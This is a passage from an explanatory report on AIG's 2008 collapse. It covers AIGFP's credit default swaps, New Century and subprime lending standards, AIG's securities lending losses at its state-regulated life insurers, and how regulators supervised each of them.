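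The formula also requires a price, and these slices rarely traded, so the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether one had lost 5 percent of its value or 15. On $1 billion with a 4 percent threshold, the formula gives $10 million for the smaller loss and $110 million for the larger. The contracts generally provided a way to settle such disputes, such as asking other dealers for quotes, but in a frozen market those dealers might not have a reliable price either.

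### The decision to stop

S&P took away AIG's AAA rating in March 2005 over weak internal controls and downgraded the company again in June after it corrected its accounts. Maurice Greenberg, who had left as chief executive that spring, later argued that AIG should have stopped selling the swaps at that point because buyers could now demand more collateral. The Congressional Oversight Panel found no evidence that he had urged this at the time, although he was still a large shareholder. AIG made more than half of its cumulative swap sales after the two downgrades, according to McDonald and Paulson.

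In mid-2005 AIGFP's head trader began to suspect that new subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit records, were riskier than older ones. According to Cassano, a group at the unit spent some months gathering information and did not fully agree on what it meant. Worries about the mortgages led AIGFP to decide at the end of the year to stop covering CDOs that contained subprime mortgages, and it told the market in February 2006. Some of its competitors were expanding at the time.

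Finn testified that AIGFP already had $80 billion of swaps and commitments by that point. It completed the deals it had promised, including a handful of subprime deals in early 2006, and went on covering CDOs that contained no subprime loans. Its exposure to recent mortgages also grew without any new contracts, because the managers of some CDOs could replace loans that had been repaid or had defaulted. The Congressional Oversight Panel calculated that about 26 percent of the portfolio ended up in securities from 2006 and 2007, the worst years. Of that portion, 37 percent, or roughly a tenth of the whole portfolio, was subprime or Alt-A, a grade between subprime and prime. Most of the subprime exposure dated from 2004 and 2005, when AIGFP was still willing to take it on.

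AIGFP could have bought protection on the swaps it already had. Cassano testified that the unit discussed this and decided that the older loans were sound. AIG's lawyers told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had found no evidence of such a discussion at the time. By both accounts, AIGFP did not hedge the portfolio when it stopped selling protection. It added small hedges during 2006, but far less than a portfolio of more than $70 billion needed.

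### Who supervised the unit

State insurance regulators supervised AIG's American insurers but had no authority over AIGFP. New York's insurance superintendent told the Senate Banking Committee that AIGFP was not a licensed insurer. According to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011), the commission thought that insurance regulation would have required AIG to keep adequate reserves and barred it from agreeing to post collateral. That ban would have prevented the collateral calls. The commission blamed the deregulation of derivatives for the states' lack of authority, although the 2000 act's override of state law did not mention insurance.

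The Securities and Exchange Commission did not supervise AIGFP or the AIG parent either. That left OTS, which mainly supervised savings banks, or thrifts. AIG opened a small thrift in 2000, which put the whole group under OTS supervision under federal law. The thrift held 0.14 percent of AIG's assets at the end of 2008. Some critics suspect that AIG opened it to get a lenient supervisor, and the commission's report, as Insurance Journal summarised it, lists AIG's success in choosing a weak supervisor among the reasons the company failed. AIGFP had been in business for years before OTS began supervising AIG, so OTS cannot have been the reason AIG set it up.

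OTS could examine the parent company and its subsidiaries, including AIGFP, and restrict an activity if it had reasonable cause to believe that it seriously threatened the thrift. Before looking closely at an insurer in the group, OTS had to consult the insurer's own regulator, but AIGFP had no other regulator. Finn stressed that Congress had written the law to protect thrifts and their depositors, and that AIGFP never did business with AIG's thrift. OTS staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the swaps lay outside the agency's authority. The panel still concluded that OTS had "the power and the duty" to make AIG reduce its risk. OTS could not regulate credit default swaps as a product, but it had some power over the company that sold them. To use that power, it would have had to argue in 2004 or 2005 that AAA-rated swaps endangered a savings bank with about $1 billion of assets.

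There is no sign that OTS tried. Its examiners began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004. In March 2006 they told AIG's board that AIGFP had weaknesses in its stress tests, accounting policies, credit risk management and records of complex deals. By then AIGFP had stopped selling protection on subprime CDOs. After another review in early 2007, OTS recommended that AIGFP reconsider the assumptions in its models because subprime loans were getting worse. OTS took formal enforcement action that year against the thrift, over its mortgage lending, and required AIG to set aside $128 million for borrowers. It did not lower its rating of the parent company until March 2008. Its acting director, Scott Polakoff, later said that OTS should have told AIG to stop selling the swaps and start reducing the portfolio before December 2005. His statement is hard to reconcile with the view that the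 swaps were outside the agency's authority.

The French bank supervisor, the Commission Bancaire, coordinated European oversight of AIG. EU rules let a foreign financial group rely on its home supervisor if European authorities judged that supervisor equivalent to their own. The Commission Bancaire accepted OTS as equivalent in January 2007. The Congressional Oversight Panel, relying on what OTS staff told it, says this exempted AIGFP's London business from British and other European oversight except where it affected Banque AIG. The decision gave OTS no new powers. It came a year after AIGFP had stopped covering subprime CDOs, so it can't explain how the portfolio grew.

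### What AIG told investors

Outsiders could see very little of this. The swaps did not appear directly on AIG's balance sheet, although McDonald and Paulson calculate that they increased its economic size by about half. AIG's annual report for 2006 put the credit default swaps it had sold at $483.6 billion in total but did not say what kinds of debt they covered. The term "multi-sector" does not appear in that report but appears 23 times in the next one, and references to "super senior" rose from four to 114.

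AIG first told the public about its swaps on multi-sector CDOs in a call with investors on August 9, 2007. On that call, Cassano said it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario of AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions". Buyers began demanding collateral that summer.

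## 1994 to 2007: lightly supervised mortgage lenders and falling lending standards

Many of the subprime loans behind CDOs like those AIGFP covered came from independent mortgage lenders, companies that were neither banks nor owned by banks. The biggest lent tens of billions of dollars a year with very little money of their own.

### How a loan passes through an independent lender

An independent mortgage company has no deposits, so it borrows through a warehouse line, a credit line from a bank or securities firm secured by the new mortgages. Suppose a family wants to borrow $200,000. The warehouse lender advances 98 percent, or $196,000, and the mortgage company adds $4,000. A few weeks later the company sells the loan, along with thousands of others, for 102 cents on the dollar. It receives $204,000, repays the $196,000 and gets its own $4,000 back. The remaining $4,000 has to cover interest,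 wages and the broker's commission, and whatever is left is profit. The company can then put its original $4,000 into another loan. If it does this every month, it lends $600 a year for every $1 of its own.

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows one pool of 3,949 subprime mortgages, worth $881 million, through securitization. The loans all came from the California lender New Century Financial. Goldman Sachs bought them in 2006 and turned them into securities.

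The mortgage company keeps some responsibility for a loan after selling it. The buyer can usually hand the loan back if the borrower misses one of the first payments or if the company described the loan wrongly. If the $200,000 loan comes back when it is worth only $150,000, the company pays $204,000 for it and loses $54,000, more than it earned, before expenses, on 13 other loans. In principle this gives the company a reason to lend carefully, but a company with little capital can buy loans back only while few are returned.

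### New Century's growth

Three men who had lost their jobs at another mortgage company founded New Century in 1995. According to the textbook case *New Century Financial Corporation*, its revenue grew from $14.5 million in 1996 to $2.4 billion in 2005. That year it made or bought more than $56 billion of mortgages, most of them through a network of 35,000 independent brokers. The Center for Public Integrity (2009) counted at least $75.9 billion of high-interest loans from New Century between 2005 and 2007.

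About three-quarters of its lending in 2005 was in interest-only loans or "stated-income" loans, for which applicants simply reported what they earned. Until that autumn, its staff processed applications with an outdated computer system that one manager said let users "finagle anything".

In a 2004 memo, New Century's general counsel, Terry Theologides, pointed out that the company judged whether borrowers could afford a loan by its low initial rate, without considering the higher rate that would follow. He warned that borrowers who could not refinance after two years would then be at high risk of default, and he thought the company should not make such loans. The memo, which ABA Journal's *New Century GC Sounded Early Warning About Subprime Exposure* describes, had no apparent effect.

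After New Century failed, a bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Michael Missal to examine its accounts. His 581-page report concluded that the company had "a brazen obsession with increasing loan originations", according to The D&O Diary's *New Century Examiner's Report Faults KPMG, Company Officials* (2008).

### How buy-back demands and credit lines ended it

Demands to buy back loans multiplied in 2006 as house prices stopped rising and more borrowers defaulted early. New Century had no automated way to track these demands until late that year and no formal policy for calculating how much to set aside for them. The SEC later alleged that executives received weekly reports on the problem titled "Storm Watch". It also alleged that the company changed its accounting for buy-backs in the second and third quarters without telling investors, and that the change made profits look higher. New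 Century sold $142.5 million of new shares in the second half of the year, according to the SEC complaint.

Missal found that the reserve for buy-backs in the third quarter was too low by as much as 1,000 percent. New Century reported a profit of $63.5 million for that quarter, according to National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*. Missal also faulted the auditor, KPMG, which "strongly disagreed". A chief financial officer who arrived in November 2006 asked why the reserve was so small, which prompted a closer look at the method for calculating it. On February 7, 2007, New Century announced that it would have to correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2006.

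The announcement alarmed the warehouse lenders. A company that makes $200 million of loans a day and holds each for 20 working days has $4 billion of mortgages on its credit lines. If the lenders cut their advances from 98 to 94 percent of the mortgages' value, it needs another $160 million immediately. In early March, lenders demanded $150 million from New Century within about a week. When Asset Securitization Report published *New Century rejects loan applications amid cash crunch, bankruptcy rumors*, the company still owed five of those lenders $80 million of that amount. One of its agreements with Citigroup required it to always keep at least $60 million in cash.

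New Century stopped taking applications on March 8. According to Mortgage Daily, Bank of America said New Century had failed to meet the bank's demands for cash, and the bank moved to make the company buy back about $600 million of loans it had financed. New Century filed for bankruptcy on April 2. Creditors later filed claims for $35.1 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The warehouse lenders could refuse to renew their funding, just as holders of commercial paper could, so New Century suffered a run even though it had no depositors. It received no federal bailout money, but several of its lenders were large supervised banks, and investors around the world already owned most of the mortgages it had made.

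### How much of the lending lay outside

Michael Barr, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave Congress rough shares of subprime lending in 2008:

| Type of lender | Share of subprime loans | Federal bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mortgage companies | about 50% | none |
| Affiliates of banks and thrifts | about 30% | possible, but no routine examinations |
| Banks and thrifts | about 20% | regular examinations |

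Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, also stressed the role of independent companies in high-cost lending. He noted that they sold nearly all the mortgages they made, according to The Truth About Mortgage's *Study Originate to Distribute Model to Blame for Mortgage Crisis*.

About half of subprime lending was done by companies outside federal bank supervision, and the other half by companies that federal supervisors had the authority to oversee. The Federal Reserve could examine the mortgage affiliates of bank holding companies, but in 1998 it adopted a formal policy of not routinely examining them for consumer protection. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, wanted it to send examiners in. Some of the best-known lenders that failed, such as Washington Mutual and IndyMac, were federally supervised thrifts.

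### Who could have stopped the loans

Independent lenders needed a state licence. California required them to keep a net worth of only $250,000 and to file audited accounts every year. New Century, which had $26 billion of assets in 2005, told the state in June 2007 that it could not file the accounts because of its bankruptcy. In September 2007 the state gave notice that it intended to revoke the company's licence (California DFPI, 2013). By then New Century had not taken an application for six months.

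States could also restrict the loans themselves. By early 2004 more than 30 had passed laws against predatory lending (loans on abusive terms). Georgia's 2002 law was among the toughest because it could make whoever bought a loan liable for the original lender's violations. In January 2003 Standard & Poor's responded by refusing to rate securities that contained such loans, which interrupted their securitization. Under pressure from the loss of credit, Georgia's legislature weakened the law within two months.

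The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, summarises a study in which foreclosure rates in June 2008 were 12 percent higher in states without strong laws of this kind. The two groups of states also differed in other ways, such as how much house prices had risen, so the gap does not measure the effect of the laws alone.

The federal Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted harsh terms in the most expensive refinancing loans. It originally applied to loans whose interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the yield on Treasury bonds, or whose fees exceeded 8 percent of the loan. The act also directed the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair or deceptive practices in mortgage lending generally. That power covered every lender, including independent lenders, although other agencies would have had to enforce the rules against the independent ones.

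The Federal Reserve made modest use of the act in December 2001, when it lowered the interest threshold for first mortgages to 8 percentage points above Treasury yields and counted more charges as fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Federal Reserve economists had expected the new thresholds to cover up to 38 percent of subprime loans. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the thresholds, and by late 2005 the rules covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans. With Treasury yields near 5 percent in 2006, the rules applied to a first mortgage only if its rate was about 13 percent, and many subprime loans started at 8 or 9 percent. The Federal Reserve did not adopt a rule requiring lenders to consider whether borrowers could repay higher-priced mortgages until July 2008, and the rule took effect in October 2009.

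The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, meanwhile exempted them from some state lending rules. In 2003 it decided that Georgia's law did not bind national banks, and in January 2004 it extended the decision to state laws on credit terms in general. It argued that separate rules in each state imposed heavy costs on banks, especially small ones that operated in several states. It did forbid national banks to lend based mainly on what a house would sell for in foreclosure. The exemption did not apply to independent lenders such as New Century, which still had to follow state law.

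### Loan quality year by year

Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, measured how far lending standards fell. Their database covered roughly half of the subprime market, where the number of new loans each year more than quadrupled after 2001. They compared how loans made in each year performed, after adjusting for the borrower's credit record and other traits, the terms of the loan, local house prices and the state of the economy. On this measure, loans got worse for six years in a row before the crisis.

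Rising house prices hid the decline in lending standards, especially from 2003 to 2005. Suppose a borrower has a $200,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house and can't afford the payments. If the price rises 10 percent, the borrower can sell or refinance and repay the loan in full. If it falls 10 percent, a sale leaves a debt of $20,000, and default becomes likely. The lender made the same mistake in both cases but takes no loss in the first.

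Demyanyk and Van Hemert also found signs that the firms turning mortgages into securities had some idea that lending standards were falling. The extra interest charged on loans that were large relative to the value of the house grew over the period, as it would if lenders had come to see those loans as riskier.

The yearly figures fit less well with a sudden collapse in lending standards. The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) reports that about 10 percent of loans made between 2001 and 2005 were in trouble within a year, compared with about 20 percent of those made in 2006 and 2007. It found no loosening of standards in 2006 large enough to explain the jump. The loans had already been getting worse gradually when house prices quickly changed direction.

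### Did selling loans make lenders careless?

A lender that will soon sell a mortgage has less reason to check the borrower. It is hard to test this by comparing sold loans with loans that lenders kept, because the two groups may differ from the start. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) instead compared almost identical borrowers whose loans were not equally easy to sell. They used credit scores near 620 because, by an industry rule of thumb, investors bought loans to people with scores of 620 or more much more readily than loans to people just below.

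Among subprime loans with little documentation, there were roughly twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often (for example, 11 to 12.5 percent of them compared with 10 percent of those below), even though a borrower with a score of 621 should default very slightly less often than one with 619. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took more care with loans below 620 because they might have to keep them. The gap appeared only among loans with little documentation, where a lender's own checks should matter most. It also shrank in Georgia and New Jersey while tough predatory lending laws made loans there hard to securitize.

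Bubb and Kaufman (2011) argue instead that lenders adopted the 620 line themselves after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised them in the 1990s to look harder at applicants below it. Checking an applicant costs about the same whatever the score, so a lender may find it worthwhile only for riskier applicants. Lenders would then screen more carefully below 620 even if they intended to keep every loan, and that alone would make loans just above the line default more often than those just below it. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans in which lending and defaults jumped at 620 but the share securitized did not.

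Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman did not accept this. Both sides agree that lenders screened less above 620 and that defaults rose as a result. They disagree about whether easier sale was the cause, and evidence from the 620 cutoff can settle that only if the cutoff came from investors.

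*Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2011) compares banks that made mortgages in order to sell them with banks that sold few of theirs. When investors stopped buying mortgages in 2007, the first group was left holding many loans it had meant to sell, and it then suffered more defaults than the second. Differences in borrowers' recorded credit quality, in location or in the banks' cost of capital did not explain the gap. It was wider at banks with little capital, whose owners had less to lose. All of these lenders were regularly supervised banks, so the incentive to neglect screening affected lenders inside the regulatory perimeter too.

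In a separate 2009 study, the economists who had examined the 620 line found that the more heavily regulated lenders made the worse loans. They suggested that independent lenders might have been more careful because warehouse lenders could cut off their funding. New Century's record offers little support for this, since its lenders acted only after it had admitted errors in its accounts.

Selling loans may also have distorted the models investors relied on. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. As securitization spread, lenders based interest rates more on facts they could pass on to a buyer, such as a credit score, and less on what a loan officer might learn from talking to the applicant. Models built on older loans reflected those extra checks, so they predicted too few defaults as lenders relied less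 on them, particularly for borrowers with low scores or few documents.

### The 2004 order as an experiment

Di Maggio and Kermani (2017), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, used the Comptroller's order to estimate how extra lending affects an economy. The order changed the rules for national banks only in states with predatory lending laws, and it had the most effect in counties where those banks did much of the lending. If lending grew faster in those counties than elsewhere after 2004, the order is a plausible reason.

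They estimate that the order raised annual lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. They associate this with a 3.3 percent rise in the annual growth rate of house prices and a 2.2 percent increase in jobs in businesses that serve local customers. Lending, house prices and these jobs then fell sharply. During the boom, the extra credit reduced missed payments, which made the places with the most new lending look the safest for several years. Missed payments rose in the bust as a result of the same credit.

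Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks in states with predatory lending laws began making more loans with prepayment penalties, which those laws had restricted. Where these banks had a large share of the market, lenders outside the Comptroller's authority responded with more interest-only loans, adjustable rates and deferred repayments, which state laws did not restrict. Looser rules for supervised banks thus led to riskier lending by their less supervised rivals, the reverse of what Goodhart's boundary problem predicts.

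### A shared mistake about house prices

A rival account puts less weight on incentives and supervision. On this view, lenders and investors knew roughly how risky the loans would be if house prices fell, but didn't believe prices would fall much. In August 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers, a securities firm that packaged many subprime loans, estimated that a pool of such loans would lose about 17 percent if prices fell 5 percent a year for three years. The loss estimate was reasonable, but the analysts gave that scenario only a 5 percent probability.

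Loans made in 2006 defaulted more often on average than even the riskiest category of loans made in 2004, so a shift towards riskier types of loan cannot explain most of the increase in defaults. Lenders were already securitizing about 65 percent of new mortgages in 1993, compared with about 68 percent in 2006, although government-backed companies guaranteed much of the earlier volume. AIGFP kept the risk on its mortgage swaps, which would have made little sense if it had expected the loans to fail.

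Mistaken beliefs about house prices do not explain why banks that sold most of their mortgages did worse than banks that kept them, since both faced the same housing market. Nor do such beliefs explain the six-year decline in loan quality that Demyanyk and Van Hemert found after adjusting for house prices, though that finding depends on how well their model separates the effect of prices from other factors. Falling prices probably determined when the losses came and much of their size, while weak screening left more borrowers who could not cope when prices fell.

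Theologides's memo fits both accounts. He warned about borrowers who would need to refinance after two years, but an executive who was sure that house prices would keep rising could agree with him and still approve the loans. The research on the 2004 order also makes it harder to treat the beliefs as a separate cause, because the extra lending pushed up house prices and reduced missed payments for a time, and lenders and investors could take both as evidence that the loans were sound.

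## 2003 to 2008: securities lending inside AIG's state-regulated insurers

AIG's life insurers also bet on subprime mortgages with borrowed money. They lent their corporate bonds to banks and securities dealers for cash, and an AIG affiliate invested most of it in mortgage-related securities. The US life insurers, all supervised by state regulators, lost about $21 billion this way in 2008.

### Following $100 of cash

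The insurers put their bonds into a common pool, and the affiliate lent them out, nearly always for one month. Suppose it lends $98 of an insurer's bonds and takes $100 in cash, the usual 102 percent of the bonds' value. If it divides the cash as AIG did at the end of 2007, it puts $65 into mortgage and other asset-backed securities and $19 into corporate bonds, and keeps $16 in cash and short-term investments. These might earn $5.50 a year. The borrower gets, say, $5.20 of that as a rebate, and the insurer and the affiliate split the other 30 cents equally.

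While most borrowers renew each month, the $16 is enough to repay the few who want their cash back. If they all want it back at once, the affiliate has to sell all its investments. If the corporate bonds sell at full price and the mortgage securities sell for 52 cents on the dollar, about what a government-financed vehicle paid for AIG's remaining ones in December 2008, the affiliate raises $69. The insurer gets its $98 of bonds back but must sell $31 of them to finish repaying the borrowers, which leaves $67 to support its policies.

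The borrowers risked much less. One that had handed over $100 in cash held $98 of bonds, so if AIG failed it would lose about $2, plus the cost of any delay in selling the bonds. According to Peirce's *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (2014), most borrowers wanted a safe place to earn a good return on cash for a month and did not need AIG's bonds in particular. They therefore had little reason to stay once AIG looked unsafe.

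### More mortgages after 2005

McDonald and Paulson report that AIG had less than $30 billion of securities on loan at the end of 2003 and $88.4 billion at the end of September 2007. In 2007 its US life insurers had 19 percent of their assets out on loan. MetLife, another big lender among insurers, never lent more than 10 percent of its assets.

AIG also invested the cash differently from other lenders. McDonald and Paulson compare its portfolio with the average in a 2007 industry survey:

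| Where the borrowers' cash went | AIG, end of 2007 | Average lender, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities, including CDOs | 65% | 33% |
| Corporate bonds | 19% | 42% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 16% | 25% |

Other lenders also held these securities, but AIG held about twice the share. Peirce cites a different sample in which the average was only 26 percent.

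The buying sped up after 2005, just as AIGFP was deciding to stop covering subprime CDOs. AIG's guidelines had allowed the affiliate to put up to 50 percent of the cash into asset-backed securities in 1999 and up to 66 percent in 2003. In December 2005 AIG raised the limit to 75 percent.

AIG's managers knew about the worries over mortgage lending when they made this decision. Robert Lewis, the chief risk officer, described it as a compromise that let the investment department keep buying if it bought only the best securities. Under the new guidelines, 95 percent of the asset-backed securities generally needed AAA ratings from two agencies. The ratings gave some protection against default, but they did not ensure that the affiliate could sell the securities within a month at a decent price. Kevin McGinn, the chief credit officer, later said that some units had listened to the warnings about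 housing and that others, which he compared to "Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burns", had chosen not to.

### Borrowing more to repay borrowers

The trouble began in August 2007. Mark Hutchings, who ran the lending business, recalled coming back from vacation to find senior managers asking how much subprime debt it held. AIG limited new purchases to very short-term investments and sold what it could at little or no loss. It also lent more bonds to raise cash, which expanded the program from $70 billion in August to a peak of $94 billion in October.

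AIG used some of the new cash to repay borrowers who left, and it now depended on new borrowers to avoid selling its mortgage securities at a loss. Peirce quotes the journalist Roddy Boyd, who likened this to "a giant Ponzi scheme". The comparison is too harsh, since every new borrower held real bonds as security.

The borrowers knew this and demanded better terms. AIG began paying them more in rebates than it earned on their cash. It also accepted less cash for its bonds, first 100 percent of their value, then 98 and 95. By September 2008, Credit Suisse was providing $80 for every $100 of bonds, and Barclays $73. State rules still required 102 percent, so AIG's parent company paid the difference into the pool. By the end of August, the parent had put in $3.3 billion to cover these shortfalls and losses on sales. Some of the loans brought in so little cash that AIG had to account for them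 as sales, at a loss of $2.4 billion in 2008.

### What the insurers lost

McDonald and Paulson calculated how much capital each of AIG's eleven largest US life insurers would have had at the end of 2008 without the government's rescue money. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Insurer | State | Share of assets on loan, 2007 | Securities lending loss, 2008 | Capital, end of 2008 | Capital without rescue money |
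|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG Annuity | Texas | 39.7% | 7,109 | 3,242 | −2,806 |
| American General Life | Texas | 31.3% | 3,790 | 2,844 | −240 |
| VALIC | Texas | 15.1% | 3,563 | 2,940 | −681 |
| SunAmerica Life | Arizona | 27.1% | 2,281 | 4,805 | 3,439 |
| AIG SunAmerica Life | Arizona | 6.1% | 425 | 1,317 | 1,036 |
| American General Life & Accident | Tennessee | 33.9% | 977 | 594 | −192 |
| AIG Life | Delaware | 23.6% | 870 | 465 | −214 |
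| ALICO | Delaware | 4.5% | 470 | 4,332 | 3,365 |
| American International | New York | 35.1% | 771 | 458 | −343 |
| First SunAmerica | New York | 30.3% | 654 | 550 | −397 |
| United States Life | New York | 25.1% | 395 | 305 | −151 |

Capital at eight of the eleven companies would have been below zero, by $5 billion in total. The three Texas companies suffered about two-thirds of the losses. Together, all of AIG's US life insurers would have had $3.4 billion of capital instead of $22.4 billion.

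The last column subtracts the rescue money but leaves the losses unchanged. Without a rescue, AIG would probably have had to sell more securities in September 2008 and lost more. If AIGFP had not been in trouble, however, the borrowers might have stayed and the losses might have been smaller. Comparing the losses with the insurers' starting capital is simpler and avoids this problem. By Peirce's figures, six of the eleven insurers lost more on securities lending in 2008 than the capital they had at the start of the year.

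### What state regulators saw

AIG's life insurers were based in ten states. Texas companies supplied 58 percent of the securities on loan, and Texas was the lead regulator for AIG's life insurance. New York's three companies supplied about 8 percent. Each state could examine its own insurers' investments, but no state was responsible for the whole lending pool. OTS left supervision of the insurers to the states and does not seem to have examined whether the program could create sudden demands for cash.

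Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent from 2007 to 2009, gave different accounts of how much it mattered that AIG pooled its insurers' securities lending. *Memorandum for the Record* (Noonan, 2010), a summary of his June 2010 interview with Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, records him as saying that AIG had exploited a regulatory gap by pooling the lending. A month later, in *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Dinallo (2010) denied that there had been a gap, because AIG could have made each insurer take the same risks separately. He was right that the states had enough power, but pooling gave a state whose insurers held 8 percent of the bonds less reason to use it.

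Accounts also conflict on when the states noticed the danger. Dinallo testified that New York and other states were discussing the program with AIG by July 2006, at first about how the insurers reported it. Texas and other states began a joint examination that December. The Government Accountability Office, whose finding Peirce cites, reported that the lead life insurance regulator had reviewed the program without major concerns and that the states had identified no losses before mid-2007. Texas officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the concentration in mortgage securities worried regulators when they discovered it in mid-2007.

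Dinallo's former special counsel said that in September 2007 the states told AIG to shrink the program. According to Peirce, Texas raised the issue with AIG in October and with other regulators in November. No written order exists. Dinallo said that insurers usually comply without one, and that a public order could have scared off the borrowers and warned buyers that AIG had to sell. His explanation is plausible, but his account is hard to check without a written order. Lewis did not remember the regulators playing a part. AIG's finance chief, David Herzog, said the company mainly wanted to make the program smaller relative to its balance sheet.

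The wind-down was slow because selling mortgage securities at a loss would have reduced the insurers' capital. In February 2008 AIG and Texas regulators discussed spreading it over one to two years. The states began meeting AIG every quarter, and the parent company agreed to cover the insurers' losses on sales, up to $500 million in late 2007 and $5 billion by June 2008. The US part of the program shrank from $76 billion at its peak to $58 billion on September 12, 2008, but the Congressional Oversight Panel found little evidence that the share invested in mortgage securities had fallen meaningfully. Between September 12 and the end of the month, borrowers demanded $24 billion back.

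### Were the insurers sound?

In *Testimony to the United States Senate Committee on Banking*, Dinallo (2009) defended the states by arguing that borrowers would not have run if AIGFP had not been in trouble, so the states could have finished winding down the program with manageable losses. He also said that even without a rescue, a run would have left all the life insurers solvent, because there were enough assets "in the companies and in the parent". At the same hearing, he conceded that his department's monitoring of the program before late 2007 was not "as good as it should have been" (ThinkAdvisor, *Senators Blast State Oversight Of AIG*, 2009).

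The first argument is partly convincing. The run began just as rating agencies were about to downgrade AIG, which would have set off new collateral calls at AIGFP. But other securities lenders also came under pressure in late 2008, and some paid borrowers to stay. Robert Willumstad, who became AIG's chief executive in June 2008, said he had worried more about securities lending than about the swaps, because borrowers could demand their cash for any reason. David Merkel, an actuary who had once worked for AIG, concluded that if there had been no AIGFP and no bailout, some of the life and mortgage insurers would have become insolvent but AIG as a whole would probably have survived.

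Dinallo's claim that every company would have stayed solvent is weaker. The Congressional Oversight Panel objected that the claim assumed AIGFP would not need the parent's money. New York's department later told the panel that the insurers could have coped without the parent. McDonald and Paulson's total of $3.4 billion supports this for the insurers as a group, but only if a strong insurer could have rescued a weak one. But Dinallo himself credited state law with restricting how a company could use one insurer's assets for other purposes, so SunAmerica Life in Arizona could not simply have sent its capital to AIG Annuity in Texas.

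Texas insurance commissioner Mike Geeslin called AIG's Texas insurers "currently financially sound and able to pay claims" in a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2008) in late September. In Insurance Journal's *Texas Regulators Continue to Monitor AIG’s Financial Status* (2009), he said they "remain well-capitalized" and that state law gave his department tools to intervene if the parent's situation changed. By then the three large Texas companies had received $12.8 billion of rescue money, so their capital in 2009 is weak evidence of how they would have done without it.

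Peirce, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, thinks AIG's management and the insurance regulators received too little blame because of the focus on AIGFP. "AIG was not a well-functioning company with one unregulated rogue subsidiary," she writes. In her view, the states recognised too late how aggressive the lending had become, and borrowers demanded their cash back before the regulators could fix the problem. She uses the episode to argue against giving companies like AIG another regulator. The evidence for her account of the insurers is strong, whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

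### If the states had seized the insurers

A US insurer can't file for bankruptcy. Instead, its state regulator takes control, tries to repair or sell the company, and liquidates it if that fails. Regulators compare an insurer's capital with a benchmark based on the risks it takes. They may seize the company if its capital falls below 100 percent of the benchmark, and they must if it falls below 70 percent. AIG's largest life insurers reported capital above 600 percent of the benchmark at the end of both 2007 and 2008, though the 2008 figure included rescue money.

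What borrowers could do with the bonds would then have depended on the state. Texas had adopted a model law that let them sell the bonds immediately instead of returning them. In the earlier example, a borrower there would have sold its $98 of bonds and lost about $2. The insurer would have lost the bonds but kept the mortgage securities, and could have waited for a better price. The other nine states had not adopted the law, so regulators there might have stopped borrowers from selling. This uncertainty gave borrowers a reason to return the bonds and take back their cash before any seizure.

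AIG had also said that all the assets of the participating insurers were generally available to repay borrowers, so regulators might have had to decide whether a shortfall at one insurer could become a claim on another. If an insurer could not pay its policyholders, other insurance companies would have had to help cover the claims. Peirce notes that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later acknowledged that the insurers' capital might not have covered policyholders' claims.

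### New reporting rules

Before the crisis, insurers had to report little about securities lending. One AIG life insurer explained in its accounts that it left the borrowers' cash and the matching debt off its balance sheet because its agent held the money under restrictions. A regulator who looked only at the balance sheet would not have seen the $100 that the insurer owed in the example.

New York warned all its licensed insurers about these programs in July 2008 and asked life insurers for details of theirs that September. Almost all had modest programs with conservative investments. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported that in December Dinallo told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the states coordinate their rules, that it had not yet addressed the issue as a group. By March 2009 the association had adopted rules requiring insurers to disclose more, and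 New York was drafting guidelines on the size and permitted activities of such programs.

Better disclosure would have made the debt to borrowers easier to see, but regulators might not have acted sooner. New York regulators were already discussing AIG's reporting of the program in 2006, and Dinallo said that state regulators, like almost everyone else, trusted the AAA ratings on the securities AIG had bought.

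## 1994 to 2007: the warnings, and why they were discounted

Fourteen years before the rescue, auditors working for Congress listed AIG among 15 major derivatives dealers and warned that the sudden failure of any of them could end in a bailout. Over the next decade, officials, economists and investors also warned about swaps, subprime loans, credit booms and how financial firms paid their managers, but few of them persuaded anyone with the power to act.

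### The auditors' report of 1994

The auditors worked for the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office. GAO (1994) identified seven banks, five securities firms and three insurers as the major American dealers in over-the-counter derivatives, and found extensive links between them. AIG was the largest of the three insurers, with contracts covering $198 billion, though that was less than 2 percent of the total for all 15. The rules for a dealer depended on what kind of company owned it:

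| Dealer | Examinations | Capital requirement | Reports on derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | every year or continuously | yes | quarterly |
| Affiliate of a securities firm | none | none | quarterly |
| Affiliate of an insurer | none | none | only within the parent's accounts |

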